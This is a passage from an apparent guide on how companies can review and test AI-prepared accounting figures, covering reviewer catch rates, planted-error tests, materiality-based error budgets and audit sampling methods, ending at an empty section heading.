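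The managers were also poor judges of their own reviews. When a second review was free, 98% asked for one. About 45% asked when requesting a review they didn't need would cost them money. At companies without AI agents on their organization charts, managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work made the right choice about a second review, given how many errors they had caught, only 58% of the time. A company that lets reviewers decide when they need help will often choose the wrong schedules for a second review.

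Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied accountants in their normal work, combining a survey of 277 accountants with hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms (*Journal of Accounting Research*, 2026). MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that firms using the AI software closed their monthly books 7.5 days faster and kept more detailed ledgers. However, accountants tended to follow the software's suggestions even when it proposed conflicting categories for a transaction it had low confidence in. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that junior staff were more likely to accept output the software had marked as uncertain, while senior staff intervened.

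These results describe how accountants behave but don't provide a catch rate. The firms also chose whether to use AI, so the faster close may partly reflect which firms adopted it. Choi and Xie planned an experiment with about 300 accountants to address this problem and registered it as *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024).

People can also trust a model too little. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. Auditors who thought the evidence came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller adjustments than those who thought it came from a human specialist. The AI was checking the client's work, so distrusting it left more of the possible misstatement in place. Distrust has the opposite effect when a model prepares the figures, because the accountant will check more of them.

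### Why reviewers miss errors

One reviewer with eight working days, or 64 hours, has less than two minutes for each of the example company's 2,000 figures. Software engineers limit an inspection session to about 100 lines of code because people find fewer errors in longer sessions. At 100 figures per session, 2,000 figures would take 20 sessions. In Bishop and McDaid's experiment, the share of cells that participants looked at explained about 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected.

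Heavy workloads may also make people rely more on the model. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people checked less under high load and relied more on AI for harder tasks, where it was less accurate. Reviewers who check less aren't necessarily careless, since they do all the work of an extra hour's checking while the company gets most of the benefit.

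Rare errors are probably harder to find. In visual searches such as baggage screening, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Bishop and McDaid's participants had 42 errors to find in three worksheets, but a reviewer at the example company would see only about one wrong figure in 250 if the model got 1% of its figures wrong and automatic checks caught 12 of the 20 errors. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a better model's errors, so the company can't assume that a catch rate measured with last year's model still holds.

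A fluent explanation can make a wrong figure look checked. For *Testing Gen AI platforms* (2025), the British accounting body ICAEW asked three models to draft audit planning work for a fictional retailer. The models quickly produced polished-looking reports, but none of them rounded every percentage change correctly. Newer models make fewer errors of this kind, but they can still explain a wrong figure as convincingly as a correct one. If the interest accrual is ten times too high, the model might attribute the increase to new borrowing. A reviewer should ask for the loan agreement before accepting that explanation.

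Reviewers who see only the answer can do little more than judge whether it looks reasonable. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, found no evidence that this "eyeballing" substantially reduces errors or reliably catches the most serious ones. Eyeballing is particularly poor at catching omissions, because a missing accrual gives the reviewer nothing to question.

Errors can get through review even when they would take only minutes to check. In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report to a government department on a system for enforcing the conditions of welfare payments. A university researcher noticed that it cited works that did not exist, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee of about A$440,000. The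 known errors were in the report's references and text, not in accounting figures, but anyone who had looked up the sources before delivery could have found them.

### What helps reviewers find more

Recalculating a figure independently works best when the reviewer does it before seeing the model's answer. For the interest accrual, the reviewer would start from the loan contract. This can catch a wrong formula as well as a wrong input, but only if the reviewer reads the contract correctly. Recalculation is also hard for complex schedules. Panko points out that the only way to know the right answer for a complicated spreadsheet may be to build another one, which can have errors too.

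Links from each figure to its source document or cell reduce the time the reviewer spends searching and leave more for checking. The reviewer still has to open the links, because a model can cite the wrong document, as one often did in FinBalance. Links also can't reveal omissions. To find those, the reviewer has to start from a separate list, such as last month's accruals or the company's active contracts, and look for items missing from the schedule.

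The same problem affects any report that a reviewer uses to find errors. If the model also prepares the list of differences above $250,000, it may leave one out. PCAOB staff tell auditors who test a review to also test the accuracy and completeness of the reports the reviewer relied on.

Adding a second or third reviewer catches more errors, but fewer than independent reviews would. In one of Panko's experiments, individuals found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%, while three independent reviews would have found 95%. The additional errors that teams found were mostly the ones that individuals found hardest. When Bishop and McDaid pooled the corrections of every possible group of three students, the average share of errors found rose from 58% to 81%.

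### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in the material they check. Suppose someone outside the example company's review team plants 40 errors in a copy of the model's schedules and keeps a list of them. If the reviewers find 26, their catch rate is 65%. With only 40 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 78%.

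The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If the reviewers found 13 real errors in the same schedules, and caught real errors at the same 65% rate, the schedules originally had about 20 and seven remain. If the catch rate were 50%, 13 would remain, and at 78%, about four would.

The method fails if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. Aurigemma and Panko describe this problem in software engineering. People tend to invent simple errors, so the estimates worked for easy errors and failed for difficult ones. The best errors to plant are therefore the model's own past mistakes, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred. For a strong model, that means planting figures on the wrong basis and omitted accruals more often than swapped digits.

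The company must also keep the planted errors out of its real books, because one left in the ledger after the test is a deliberate misstatement. It can plant them in copies of the schedules instead, as long as the reviewers don't know which schedules are copies. Someone then has to correct any real errors the reviewers find in the live version.

### How much review each figure needs

Checking all 2,000 figures equally would give a $10,000 figure as much attention as a $1m one. A better rule starts from the error that is likely to remain:

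Expected error left = chance that the figure is wrong × likely size of the error × share of errors the review misses

Assume that an ordinary review misses 40% of errors, an independent recalculation misses 10%, and a wrong figure is typically wrong by a fifth.

| Figure | Chance it is wrong | Left after ordinary review | Left after recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m, established formula | 2% | $1,600 | $400 |
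| $200,000, new formula | 10% | $1,600 | $400 |
| $10,000, established formula | 2% | $16 | $4 |

Recalculation removes another $1,200 of expected error from each of the first two figures, but only $12 from the third. A $200,000 figure with a new formula therefore deserves as much attention as a $1m figure with a proven one. The chance of error is also higher after a change of model or supplier terms, or when the model interprets a contract. A low confidence score from the software can be another warning, if the company's tests have shown that figures with low scores are wrong more often.

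The example company might divide its figures like this:

| Group | Figures | Recorded total | Review before sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 or more, or high risk | 60 | $75m | A second person recalculates the figure from source documents without seeing the model's answer, and the controller signs |
| Other figures of $100,000 or more | 240 | $45m | A reviewer opens the source documents, checks the formula and signs |
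| The rest | 1,700 | $30m | A reviewer reads every new or changed formula, checks a random sample and signs for the group |

If a recalculation takes 30 minutes, a check in the second group takes 10, and the reviewers spend 5 minutes on each of 100 sampled figures, the work takes about 78 hours, plus the time to read formulas. Recalculating all 2,000 figures would take 1,000 hours.

The company should treat all the figures from one formula as a single item. The formula behind the 300 refunds of $5,000 therefore belongs in the first group, because the refunds total $1.5m. An accrual recorded as $5,000 that should be $600,000 would fall into the last group if the company looked only at the recorded amount. The company should therefore group each item by the largest of its recorded amount, last month's amount and the budgeted amount. Any figure that determines whether the company meets a loan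 condition or pays a bonus also belongs in the first group, whatever its size.

The controller's signature covers more than 1,900 figures that nobody has recalculated. It would be a formality if no checks supported it, as the PCAOB recognises in its alert, but recalculating every figure would not remove every error either. The certifying executives could never redo the accounts personally, and section 302 requires them to certify what they know and take responsibility for the controls.

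A sign-off is more than a formality if the reviewer could have refused it, the file records what the reviewer did, and the company knows roughly what share of errors such a review catches. The company can measure that share directly by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 26 of 40, the controller has some basis for signing. If they find only four, the controller should not sign based on that review, and the company has to recalculate more of the figures or stop using the model for them.

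## From a money threshold to an allowable error rate

A company that knows what share of errors its checks and reviewers catch can work out what error rate it can allow in its model's figures. It estimates how much error will get past both and compares that with the amount it can accept. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, the example company could tolerate errors in up to about 5.6% of the figures its model produces. Under worse assumptions, the limit is below 1%.

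### The error budget equation

Expected residual error = N × p × (1 − c1) × (1 − c2) × m

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from | Example company |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Number of figures the model prepares | The schedules and entries themselves | 2,000 |
| p | Raw error rate | Comparing the model's figures with the correct amounts, using the company's own documents | 2% (assumed) |
| c1 | Catch rate of the automatic checks | Running the checks on the model's past errors | 60% (assumed) |
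| c2 | Catch rate of the reviewers, among errors the checks missed | Planting errors of that kind in copies of the schedules | 50% (assumed) |
| m | Average size of the remaining errors, ignoring direction | The errors that got past both stages in those tests | $50,000 (assumed) |

At a raw error rate of 2%, the model gets 40 figures wrong. The checks catch 60% of them, or 24, and reviewers catch 50% of the other 16. Eight errors remain, with an expected total of $400,000. The reviewers' 50% catch rate is within the range found in experiments with human reviewers, but the 60% rate for the checks is a placeholder until the company has tested its own.

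To measure p, the company needs correct answers, and a second model can't reliably supply them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. When a model graded a less accurate one, it overstated that model's accuracy because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

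Catching an error should count only if someone also corrects it properly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food aid, assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it is able to detect and that staff correct 80% of those, which fixes 64% of the detectable errors. Types of error that the AI can't detect remain uncorrected.

The average size of an error is also easy to get wrong. Caster, Massey and Wright point out that researchers studying accounting errors have mostly used errors that auditors detected, assuming that undetected errors are similar. A company that averages only the errors its reviewers found makes the same assumption.

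### Why the average is not a safe limit

The example company's performance materiality of $1.5m equals 30 errors of $50,000 if they all go in the same direction, or 1.5% of 2,000 figures. One error in five gets past both stages (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), so 30 remaining errors correspond to 150 errors before those stages, a raw rate of 7.5%.

If the company set its tolerance there, a model that exactly met it would leave 30 errors on average, and more than 30 nearly half the time. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when many figures each have a small, independent chance of being wrong. If λ is the expected number of errors, then:

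Chance of exactly k errors = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Adding up the chances for 0 to 30 errors gives the probability of staying within the limit.

| Expected errors after review | Residual rate | Raw rate | Chance of more than 30 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 45% |
| 25 | 1.25% | 6.25% | 14% |
| 22.4 | 1.12% | 5.6% | 5% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1% |

The 5% is the company's choice. The Australian version of ISA 320, issued by the AUASB, says only that the risk should be "appropriately low". With 22.4 expected errors, the chance that the model's errors alone exceed overall materiality of $2.0m is about 0.03%. The accounts will contain other misstatements too, so the limit is less cautious than this figure suggests.

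The starting amount matters at least as much as the probability. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), written for audits of federal bodies, generally sets performance materiality at one-third of overall materiality, not the 75% used here. At one-third, the example company would have about $667,000, enough for 13 errors. The expected number of errors after review could then be no more than 8.5, and the raw error rate no more than 2.1%.

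### What happens when the assumptions change

The base case assumes that errors are independent, equal in size and all in the same direction. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the limit, with the chance of exceeding $1.5m kept at 5%.

| Case | Expected errors allowed after review | Residual rate | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 22.4 | 1.12% | 5.6% |
| Random directions, with netting | 234 | 11.7% | 59% |
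| 2% of errors are $2m, with the same average | 2.6 | 0.13% | 0.6% |
| Errors come in groups of ten | 13.7 | 0.68% | 3.4% |
| Checks and reviewers miss some of the same errors | 22.4 | 1.12% | 4.3% |

If overstatements and understatements are equally likely, most of them cancel out. The net error then has a standard deviation of $50,000 × √λ, and it stays within $1.5m about 95% of the time if 1.96 × √λ is no more than 30, which allows a λ of up to about 234. That limit would be unsafe because 234 errors add up to $11.7m when their direction is ignored, almost six times overall materiality, and the SEC's staff don't let a company offset misstatements freely.

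Errors in real accounts are often mostly in one direction. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, an older review of audit research, describes studies in which errors in receivables were mostly overstatements, while errors in payables and purchases were mostly understatements. Both kinds tend to raise profit, so their effects on profit would add up. Only inventory errors were split about evenly between overstatements and understatements.

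Small errors in every figure can also add up to the whole amount. If an outdated exchange rate made all 2,000 figures 1% too high, the total error on $150m would be $1.5m. The average figure, $75,000, would be wrong by only $750, and the error in any figure below $10m would be under the clearly trivial threshold.

We can therefore infer little about the error in the total from a percentage tolerance for each figure. *FinChain* (2025), a benchmark for financial reasoning, found that its scores agreed best with expert judgement when it accepted numbers within 5%, which it describes as consistent with audit materiality. But the auditor's 5% is a share of profit, not of each figure. Panda more carefully treats errors of 0.5% to 5% as a range worth testing, without setting a fixed materiality threshold within it.

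**Large errors.** Suppose 2% of the errors are $2m each and the rest are about $10,000. The average is still $50,000, but with 22.4 expected errors, there is a 36% chance of at least one $2m error, which exceeds performance materiality on its own. If a test found 30 errors, there would be a 55% chance that none were large. The company would then estimate the average at $10,000 and allow about five times too many errors.

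The accounts in the older review did contain large errors. Many sets of receivables included items overstated by 100%, which can happen when a customer has paid in full but nobody has recorded the payment.

One misread instruction may make ten figures wrong at once. If every error belongs to such a group, and the checks and reviewers catch or miss each group as a whole, the 22.4 expected errors amount to 2.24 expected groups of ten. Four groups are enough to exceed the limit, so the chance of exceeding it rises from 5% to 19%.

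**Shared misses.** The reviewers' catch rate in the equation applies only to errors that the checks missed. A company that plants errors of every kind measures something else, because reviewers will find some that a program would have caught anyway. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two checkers with miss rates q1 and q2 whose misses have a correlation of ρ:

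Share missed by both = q1 × q2 + ρ × √(q1 × (1 − q1) × q2 × (1 − q2))

If the checks miss 40% of errors, reviewers miss 50%, and their misses are unrelated, 20% of errors get past both. The share rises to 26% with a correlation of 0.25, the value used in the table. In the worst case, reviewers miss everything that the checks missed, so the share is 40% and the raw error rate can be no more than 2.8%. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) makes the general point that layers of protection that fail for the same reasons give little more protection than one layer.

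The 0.25 is roughly the correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured between pairs of language models judging the same claims, so it is only a stand-in for the correlation between a program and an accountant. It applies more directly if the company uses a second model as a checker. Choosing a checker from a different model family lowered the correlation but made little consistent difference to how often both models accepted the same false claim, which depended more on the checker's accuracy.

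Reviewers add the most when they look for errors that the program can't detect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. An accountant who re-adds a column that a program has already totaled will catch almost nothing new.

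### Dividing performance materiality

The company can't allocate the whole $1.5m to the model's errors, because other misstatements count towards it too. It might reserve $300,000 for human errors in other figures, $200,000 for unreasonable estimates and $100,000 for known differences it has decided not to correct. Misstatements found in earlier audits are the best guide to these amounts. That leaves $900,000 for the model, or 18 errors of $50,000. To keep the chance of more than 18 errors at 5%, the expected number after review must be no more than 12.4. This allows a residual error rate of 0.62% and a raw rate of 3.1%.

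The company can divide the $900,000 among accounts.

| Accounts | Figures | Limit | Errors of $50,000 | Expected errors allowed | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier bills and accruals | 800 | $450,000 | 9 | 5.4 | 0.68% |
| Revenue and receivables | 700 | $300,000 | 6 | 3.3 | 0.47% |
| Payroll and bonuses | 500 | $150,000 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.27% |

Payroll gets the smallest share because fixed rules determine most of it, so a program can check it easily. Supplier accruals get the largest because many require the model to interpret a contract or detect a missing invoice, and errors in those tasks are harder to remove. The recorded balance alone would be a poor basis for the split because, as GAO points out, an accrued liability with a small or zero balance could be understated by a material amount.

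Auditors face a similar problem when they divide a group of companies into components and set a performance materiality amount for each one. Under the IAASB's *ISA 600 Revised*, they consider how often misstatements are likely to occur in each component and how large they may be. They ordinarily set lower amounts when they divide the group into more components. The amounts don't have to be arithmetical portions of the group's performance materiality, so their total may exceed it.

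The example company's limits show why that can be reasonable. The three accounts allow a total of 10.1 expected errors, fewer than the 12.4 allowed for the undivided total, because all three are unlikely to have unusually large errors in the same month. The company could raise each limit by $50,000, to $1.05m in total, and allow about 12.1 expected errors while keeping the chance that the combined error exceeds $900,000 under 5%. This works only if the accounts' errors are unrelated, and a wrong exchange rate could affect all three at once.

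An error rate for each account doesn't protect the company against one very large error or a fault repeated in many figures, so the company needs separate limits for these.

| Limit | Example company | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.62% of figures wrong after review | Tests the rate, and adds review or reduces the model's work if it is too high |
| Size of one error | Below $300,000 | Recalculates every figure that could be wrong by that much |
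| Total error from one cause | Below $100,000 | Adds up all figures that share a formula, instruction or exchange rate, and corrects them together |

The 0.62% frequency limit depends on the other two limits because it was calculated for independent errors of $50,000 each. A few $2m errors, or a faulty formula used 300 times, would make it meaningless.

All these amounts apply only to errors that nobody has found.

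### Figures with no allowance

Some figures shouldn't get any share of the error budget, including those that determine whether the company complies with a loan agreement, reports a profit or a loss, meets a published forecast or pays a bonus.

Suppose the example company's lender requires current assets of at least 1.5 times current liabilities. The company reports $30.1m and $20.0m, a ratio of 1.505. Overstating inventory by more than $100,000 would hide a breach, as would omitting more than about $67,000 of liabilities. The SEC's staff mention a similar case in a footnote to Bulletin 99, where an inventory adjustment that hardly matters to profit affects a working capital ratio or puts the company in default. A company that reports a profit of $40,000 has even less room, because a single missing accrual of $50,000 would hide a $10,000 loss.

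In practice, zero tolerance means that someone recalculates each of these figures and its inputs from source documents and corrects every difference, regardless of size. Some risk remains, because that person may also make a mistake. The list of figures should change with the company's position. If current assets were $40m, the company would be $10m above the lender's minimum, and the ordinary limits would be enough for that ratio.

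### Other ways to set the tolerance

#### Matching human performance

A company could accept a model that makes no more errors than the people who did the work before. Readers of the accounts would be no worse off, and managers would hold software to the same standard as staff. The comparison is also easy to explain to an audit committee.

A model that matches human accuracy may still not be accurate enough. People building spreadsheets in laboratory studies made errors in 3.9% of cells. A model that got 3.9% of its figures wrong would exceed the example company's raw limit of 3.1%. The same error rate can also carry different risks, because a person's errors are often scattered, while one faulty formula from a model can affect hundreds of figures.

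The human error rate is also hard to establish. In the older review, the median share of wrong items was 2.4% in 55 sets of receivables and 15.4% in 26 sets of inventory records. Researchers had chosen those sets because they contained many errors. Durney, Elder and Glover found in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling* that errors were significantly smaller and less frequent after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act than in earlier research. A company that uses the old rates would probably set the standard too low. It should test its own staff on the same documents as the model and require the model to perform at least as well.

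#### Minimising expected cost

The company could instead keep adding checks until the next one would cost more than it saves. Auditors already accept this reasoning to some extent. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, justifies accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the consequences of a wrong decision.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compare models by adding up the cost of running each one, the cost of waiting for its answer, and the "price of error", the amount an organisation would pay to avoid one mistake. For a medical diagnosis, they estimate the price of error at $333 by multiplying a malpractice payment of $500,000 by a chance of about 1 in 1,500 that an error leads to a lawsuit. They conclude that companies automating meaningful work should usually choose the most capable model, because mistakes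 will probably cost far more than computing. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses a related measure, the expected cost of obtaining one correct answer from a model or a human expert. This measure helps a company decide who should do the work, but it doesn't include the damage from a wrong answer that nobody notices.

Suppose independently recalculating a figure costs the example company $30 and catches 90% of errors. At a residual error rate of 1.12%, each recalculation prevents about 0.01 errors, so it pays off if an undetected error costs more than about $3,000. If a restatement would cost $3m and one undetected error in 1,000 leads to one, an undetected error costs an average of $3,000, which is about the break-even point. The company should recalculate all 2,000 figures if the chance of a restatement is one in 500 and none if it is one in 2,000, but few companies could say which of these chances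 is right.

The method also counts only the company's own costs. Investors who rely on a wrong profit figure lose money that doesn't appear in the calculation, and a company might find it cheaper to leave a material error undiscovered. Expected cost is a good way to decide where to add review once the total is within the money limit, but it shouldn't replace that limit.

#### Requiring exactness where a program can compute the figure

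Given the right inputs, a program can compute totals, currency conversions and interest accruals exactly. A company seems to have little reason to tolerate any arithmetic error in these figures beyond rounding. Recalculating them takes almost no effort, and a difference reveals a fault that might cause a larger error next time.

The objection that the law requires only reasonable detail is weak here because accuracy is inexpensive. A more serious problem is that strong models now choose the wrong inputs more often than they make arithmetic errors.

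The company therefore still needs a tolerance for the inputs, formulas and classifications that the model chooses. Suppose programs compute 1,000 of the example company's 2,000 figures exactly, and all the model's errors are in the other 1,000. The limit of 12.4 expected errors then allows a residual error rate of 1.24% in those figures, twice the earlier 0.62%. But the automatic checks mostly catch arithmetic errors, which no longer occur. If the checks catch none of the remaining errors and reviewers still catch half, the raw error rate for those figures can be at most 2.5%, lower than the 3.1% allowed before.

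## Using audit sampling to test whether the tolerance is met

The example company can accept errors in 0.62% of its model's figures after review, and $900,000 of undetected error in total. Testing whether the model stays within those limits requires comparing its figures with the correct amounts, which would take about 1,000 hours for all 2,000 figures. Auditors face the same problem with ledgers, so they check a sample of the items and use the results to estimate the error in the rest.

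### Sampling risk, tolerable rate and confidence

American auditors of public companies follow AS 2315, the PCAOB standard on sampling. The international equivalent is ISA 530, and its UK edition is the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). The standards leave most of the mathematics to the auditor. *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), explains the mathematics with tables and cases. Graham's *Audit Sampling* (2019), a later edition, covers the same methods.

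Sampling risk is the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion than checking every figure would. A company may accept a set of figures that has too many errors, or reject a set that is good enough. Accepting a bad set is worse because the wrong figures stay in the accounts, while rejecting a good one usually creates only extra work.

Sample size depends mainly on the tolerable error rate, the expected error rate and the confidence level. The tolerable rate is the highest share of wrong figures the company will accept, and the expected rate is the share it thinks it will find. The confidence level reflects how much sampling risk the company will take. At 95% confidence, a set of figures whose error rate is exactly the tolerable rate has at most a 5% chance of passing.

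Auditors mostly use these rates to test whether people followed a control, such as approving an invoice before payment. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less when the auditor relies heavily on the test, and 10% or more when there is other evidence. A missed approval doesn't always make the amount wrong, so auditors can tolerate a higher rate of missed approvals than a company can of wrong figures. A company that copies its auditor's usual sample of 45 or 60 items will therefore learn very little about whether it meets a limit of 0.62%.

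Before drawing the sample, the company has to decide what counts as an error and make sure its list of figures is complete. It also has to select figures at random, because otherwise it can't calculate the sampling risk. The FRC's standard requires auditors to treat a selected figure as misstated if they can't find the invoice behind it or check it another way. The company should do the same, or the test will leave out the figures that are hardest to check.

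### Testing how often figures are wrong

Attribute sampling estimates how often something occurs, in this case how often a figure is wrong. Suppose 1% of a very large set of figures are wrong. A figure picked at random has a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that n figures are all right is 0.99^n. The company wants that chance to be no more than 5%, so that a set this bad would rarely produce a clean sample. For any tolerable rate p:

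(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, n is 298.1, which rounds up to 299. For p = 5%, the formula gives 59, almost the same as in the PCAOB's example, where 60 items without a deviation support a 5% limit.

| Tolerable rate | Sample with no errors, very large set | Sample with no errors, set of 2,000 | Sample with one error, very large set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 58 | 93 |
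| 1% | 299 | 277 | 473 |
| 0.62% | 482 | 411 | 764 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,553 | 4,742 |

The formula applies to a set so large that checking one figure hardly changes what remains. In a set of 2,000, each check noticeably reduces the number left, so a smaller sample is enough. At a limit of 0.1%, two of the 2,000 figures would be wrong, and the company would have to check 1,553 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. GAO advises auditors that the size of the set generally matters little unless the sample is more than 10% of it.

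The smaller sample supports a conclusion only about those 2,000 figures. To test whether the model's error rate is below 0.62% in general, including next month, the company should use the sample size for a very large set, which is 482 figures.

### What one error does to the conclusion

In the PCAOB's example, a sample of 60 with no deviations passes a 5% limit and a sample with two or more does not. The example doesn't cover a sample with one deviation, which would also fail at 95% confidence. Although the best estimate of the deviation rate would be 1.7%, the highest rate consistent with the sample would be 7.7%, which is above the limit.

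If a sample of 60 figures contains one error, checking another 33 and accepting the set if they are all correct raises the risk of accepting a set with too many errors, even though one error would be acceptable in a sample planned as 93 from the start. If the true error rate is 5%, the chance of a clean first sample of 60 is 4.6%, and the chance of one error followed by 33 correct figures is another 2.7%, so the total risk is 7.3%. GAO says that expanding a sample in this way is generally inappropriate unless the auditor planned for it in advance.

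A test that allows no errors will also reject many good models. If the model's true error rate after review is 0.2%, a third of its limit, a sample of 482 contains at least one error 62% of the time. A test that uses a sample of 764 and allows one error still rejects this model 45% of the time. A company that expects to find a few errors should plan a larger sample from the start, and may need to combine several months of results. It can combine them only if the model and the way it is used have stayed the same.

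### Testing how much money is wrong

An attribute sample of 411 figures has only a 21% chance of including the one figure that is wrong by $2m. Monetary unit sampling reduces this problem by selecting dollars instead of figures, so a figure of $200,000 is twice as likely to come up as a figure of $100,000. The AICPA's guide compares each selected dollar to a hook, because it brings the whole balance that contains it into the sample.

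Suppose the example company tests its recorded total of $150m against its whole performance materiality of $1.5m, which is the highest tolerable misstatement it could use. It needs:

$150m × 3.0 / $1.5m = 300 selections

The 3.0 is the reliability factor for a sample with no errors at 95% confidence, and it comes from the same calculation as before. The tolerable misstatement is 1% of the recorded dollars, so p is 0.01. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3.0/p, or 300, compared with 299 from the attribute formula.

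Dividing $150m by 300 gives an interval of $500,000. The company picks a random starting point within the first $500,000, say the 210,000th dollar, and goes down the list adding up the recorded amounts. It selects the figure that contains the 210,000th dollar, then the one that contains the 710,000th, and so on. This method always selects figures of $500,000 or more, and it has a 15% chance of selecting a figure of average size, $75,000.

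If all the selected figures are right, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the total is not overstated by more than $1.5m. If one selected figure is recorded at $100,000 but should have been $60,000, it is overstated by 40% of its recorded amount. Auditors call this percentage the tainting.

| Term | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Basic precision | 3.0 × $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
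| Projected error | 40% × $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Extra allowance for the error found | (1.75 − 1) × $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Upper limit | | $1,850,000 |

Basic precision is the uncertainty that remains even when the sample contains no errors. To calculate the projected error, the auditor assumes that the other dollars in the interval are wrong in the same proportion as the selected figure, so an error of $40,000 becomes $200,000. The extra allowance covers the added uncertainty from finding an error. The reliability factor rises from 3.00 for no errors to 4.75 for one, an increase of 1.75. The projected error already accounts for 1 of this increase, which leaves 0.75 for the extra allowance.

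The upper limit of $1.85m is above the $1.5m tolerance, so the test fails. The best estimate of the error is still $200,000, but the sample was too small to rule out an error of more than $1.5m.

This test would have failed with any error, because basic precision took up the whole $1.5m. The AICPA's guide describes how to allow for expected errors. If the company expects about $200,000 of error, it multiplies that by an expansion factor of 1.6 and subtracts the product, $320,000, from $1.5m. Dividing the remaining $1.18m by 3.0 gives an interval of about $393,000 and 382 selections. The same 40% error then produces an upper limit of about $1.46m, so the test passes. The 82 extra selections would take about 41 hours at 30 minutes each.

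To test against the $900,000 of error it has allotted to the model, instead of the full $1.5m, the company needs a sampling interval of $300,000 and 500 selections, even if it expects no errors.

Monetary unit sampling can't replace the attribute test. If 200 figures were each overstated by $50, the projected error would be only about $10,000, but an attribute sample of 411 would include about 41 wrong figures, and the company would know that something in the process was faulty.

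### Figures that are too low or missing

Selection by recorded amount works well for overstatements but poorly for understatements. If the model records a $600,000 accrual as $5,000, the figure's chance of selection falls from certainty to 1%, and if the model omits the accrual, the chance is zero. The inability to select omitted entries is a serious weakness for testing language models, which left out far more journal entries than they miscalculated in the FinBalance tests. Attribute sampling gives the $5,000 accrual the same chance of selection as any other figure, but it can't select an omitted accrual either.

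The PCAOB notes that auditors can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. They have to start from a source that would include the omissions. For supplier bills, GAO suggests using payments made after the year-end and invoices received but not yet paid. If the example company pays $25m to suppliers in the following month, an interval of $500,000 gives 50 payments to check. For each one, someone checks when the goods or services arrived and whether the cost was recorded in the right period. A list of active contracts can reveal costs for which no invoice or payment exists yet.

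To test for recorded figures that may be too low, the company can select figures by the largest of the recorded, last month's and budgeted amounts, which it already uses to group figures for review. Zero and negative balances need separate tests because the usual selection method skips them.

Dividing the figures into groups can also show where errors are concentrated. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 figures come from leases and ten of them are wrong, while only two of the other 1,900 are. The overall error rate is 0.6%, just within the limit, but the rate for lease figures is 10%. The company could group figures by the kind of document the model had to read, or by whether it wrote the number directly or used a formula. Each group needs its own sample if the company wants a separate conclusion about it. Testing even a loose limit of 5% takes almost 60 figures from each large group, so it makes sense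 to have only a few groups.

The company should project the errors in each group separately and add up the results. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is one-twentieth of the items, so the projection is $60,000. If the auditor found the same $3,000 in 50 of 200 lease figures, the projection would be $12,000.

### One mistake in many figures

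Suppose the sample includes a $5,000 refund that the model recorded as a charge. The accounting staff correct it and describe it as a one-off. Under the FRC's standard, an auditor may treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and must first obtain a high degree of certainty that it doesn't affect the rest of the set. When a model made the error, it is safer to assume that other figures are wrong too, because the same formula or instruction probably produced them. In this example, it put the wrong sign on all 300 refunds.

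When errors have something in common, such as a product line or a type of transaction, the FRC suggests finding every item with that feature and extending the tests to all of them. A company can often do this better for a model's figures than for a person's, if it records the prompt and formula behind each one. It should correct all 300 refunds and then draw a new sample from the remaining figures, because a process that produced one bad formula may have produced others.

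A wrong sign also breaks monetary unit sampling's assumption that an item can't be wrong by more than its recorded amount. A $5,000 refund recorded as a $5,000 charge is wrong by $10,000. The tainting is 200%, so the usual upper limit could be too low. A program should check the sign of every figure before sampling starts.

Related errors don't invalidate a conclusion about this month's figures, because random selection is equally likely to pick any given wrong figure, whether or not it shares a cause with others. Predicting next month's errors is harder. If one formula produced 40 of the 482 sampled figures, those 40 provide little more evidence of the model's ability to write formulas than one figure would. To predict later errors, the company should sample formulas and instructions rather than individual figures, and spread the sample over several months.

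### After a change of model, prompt or data

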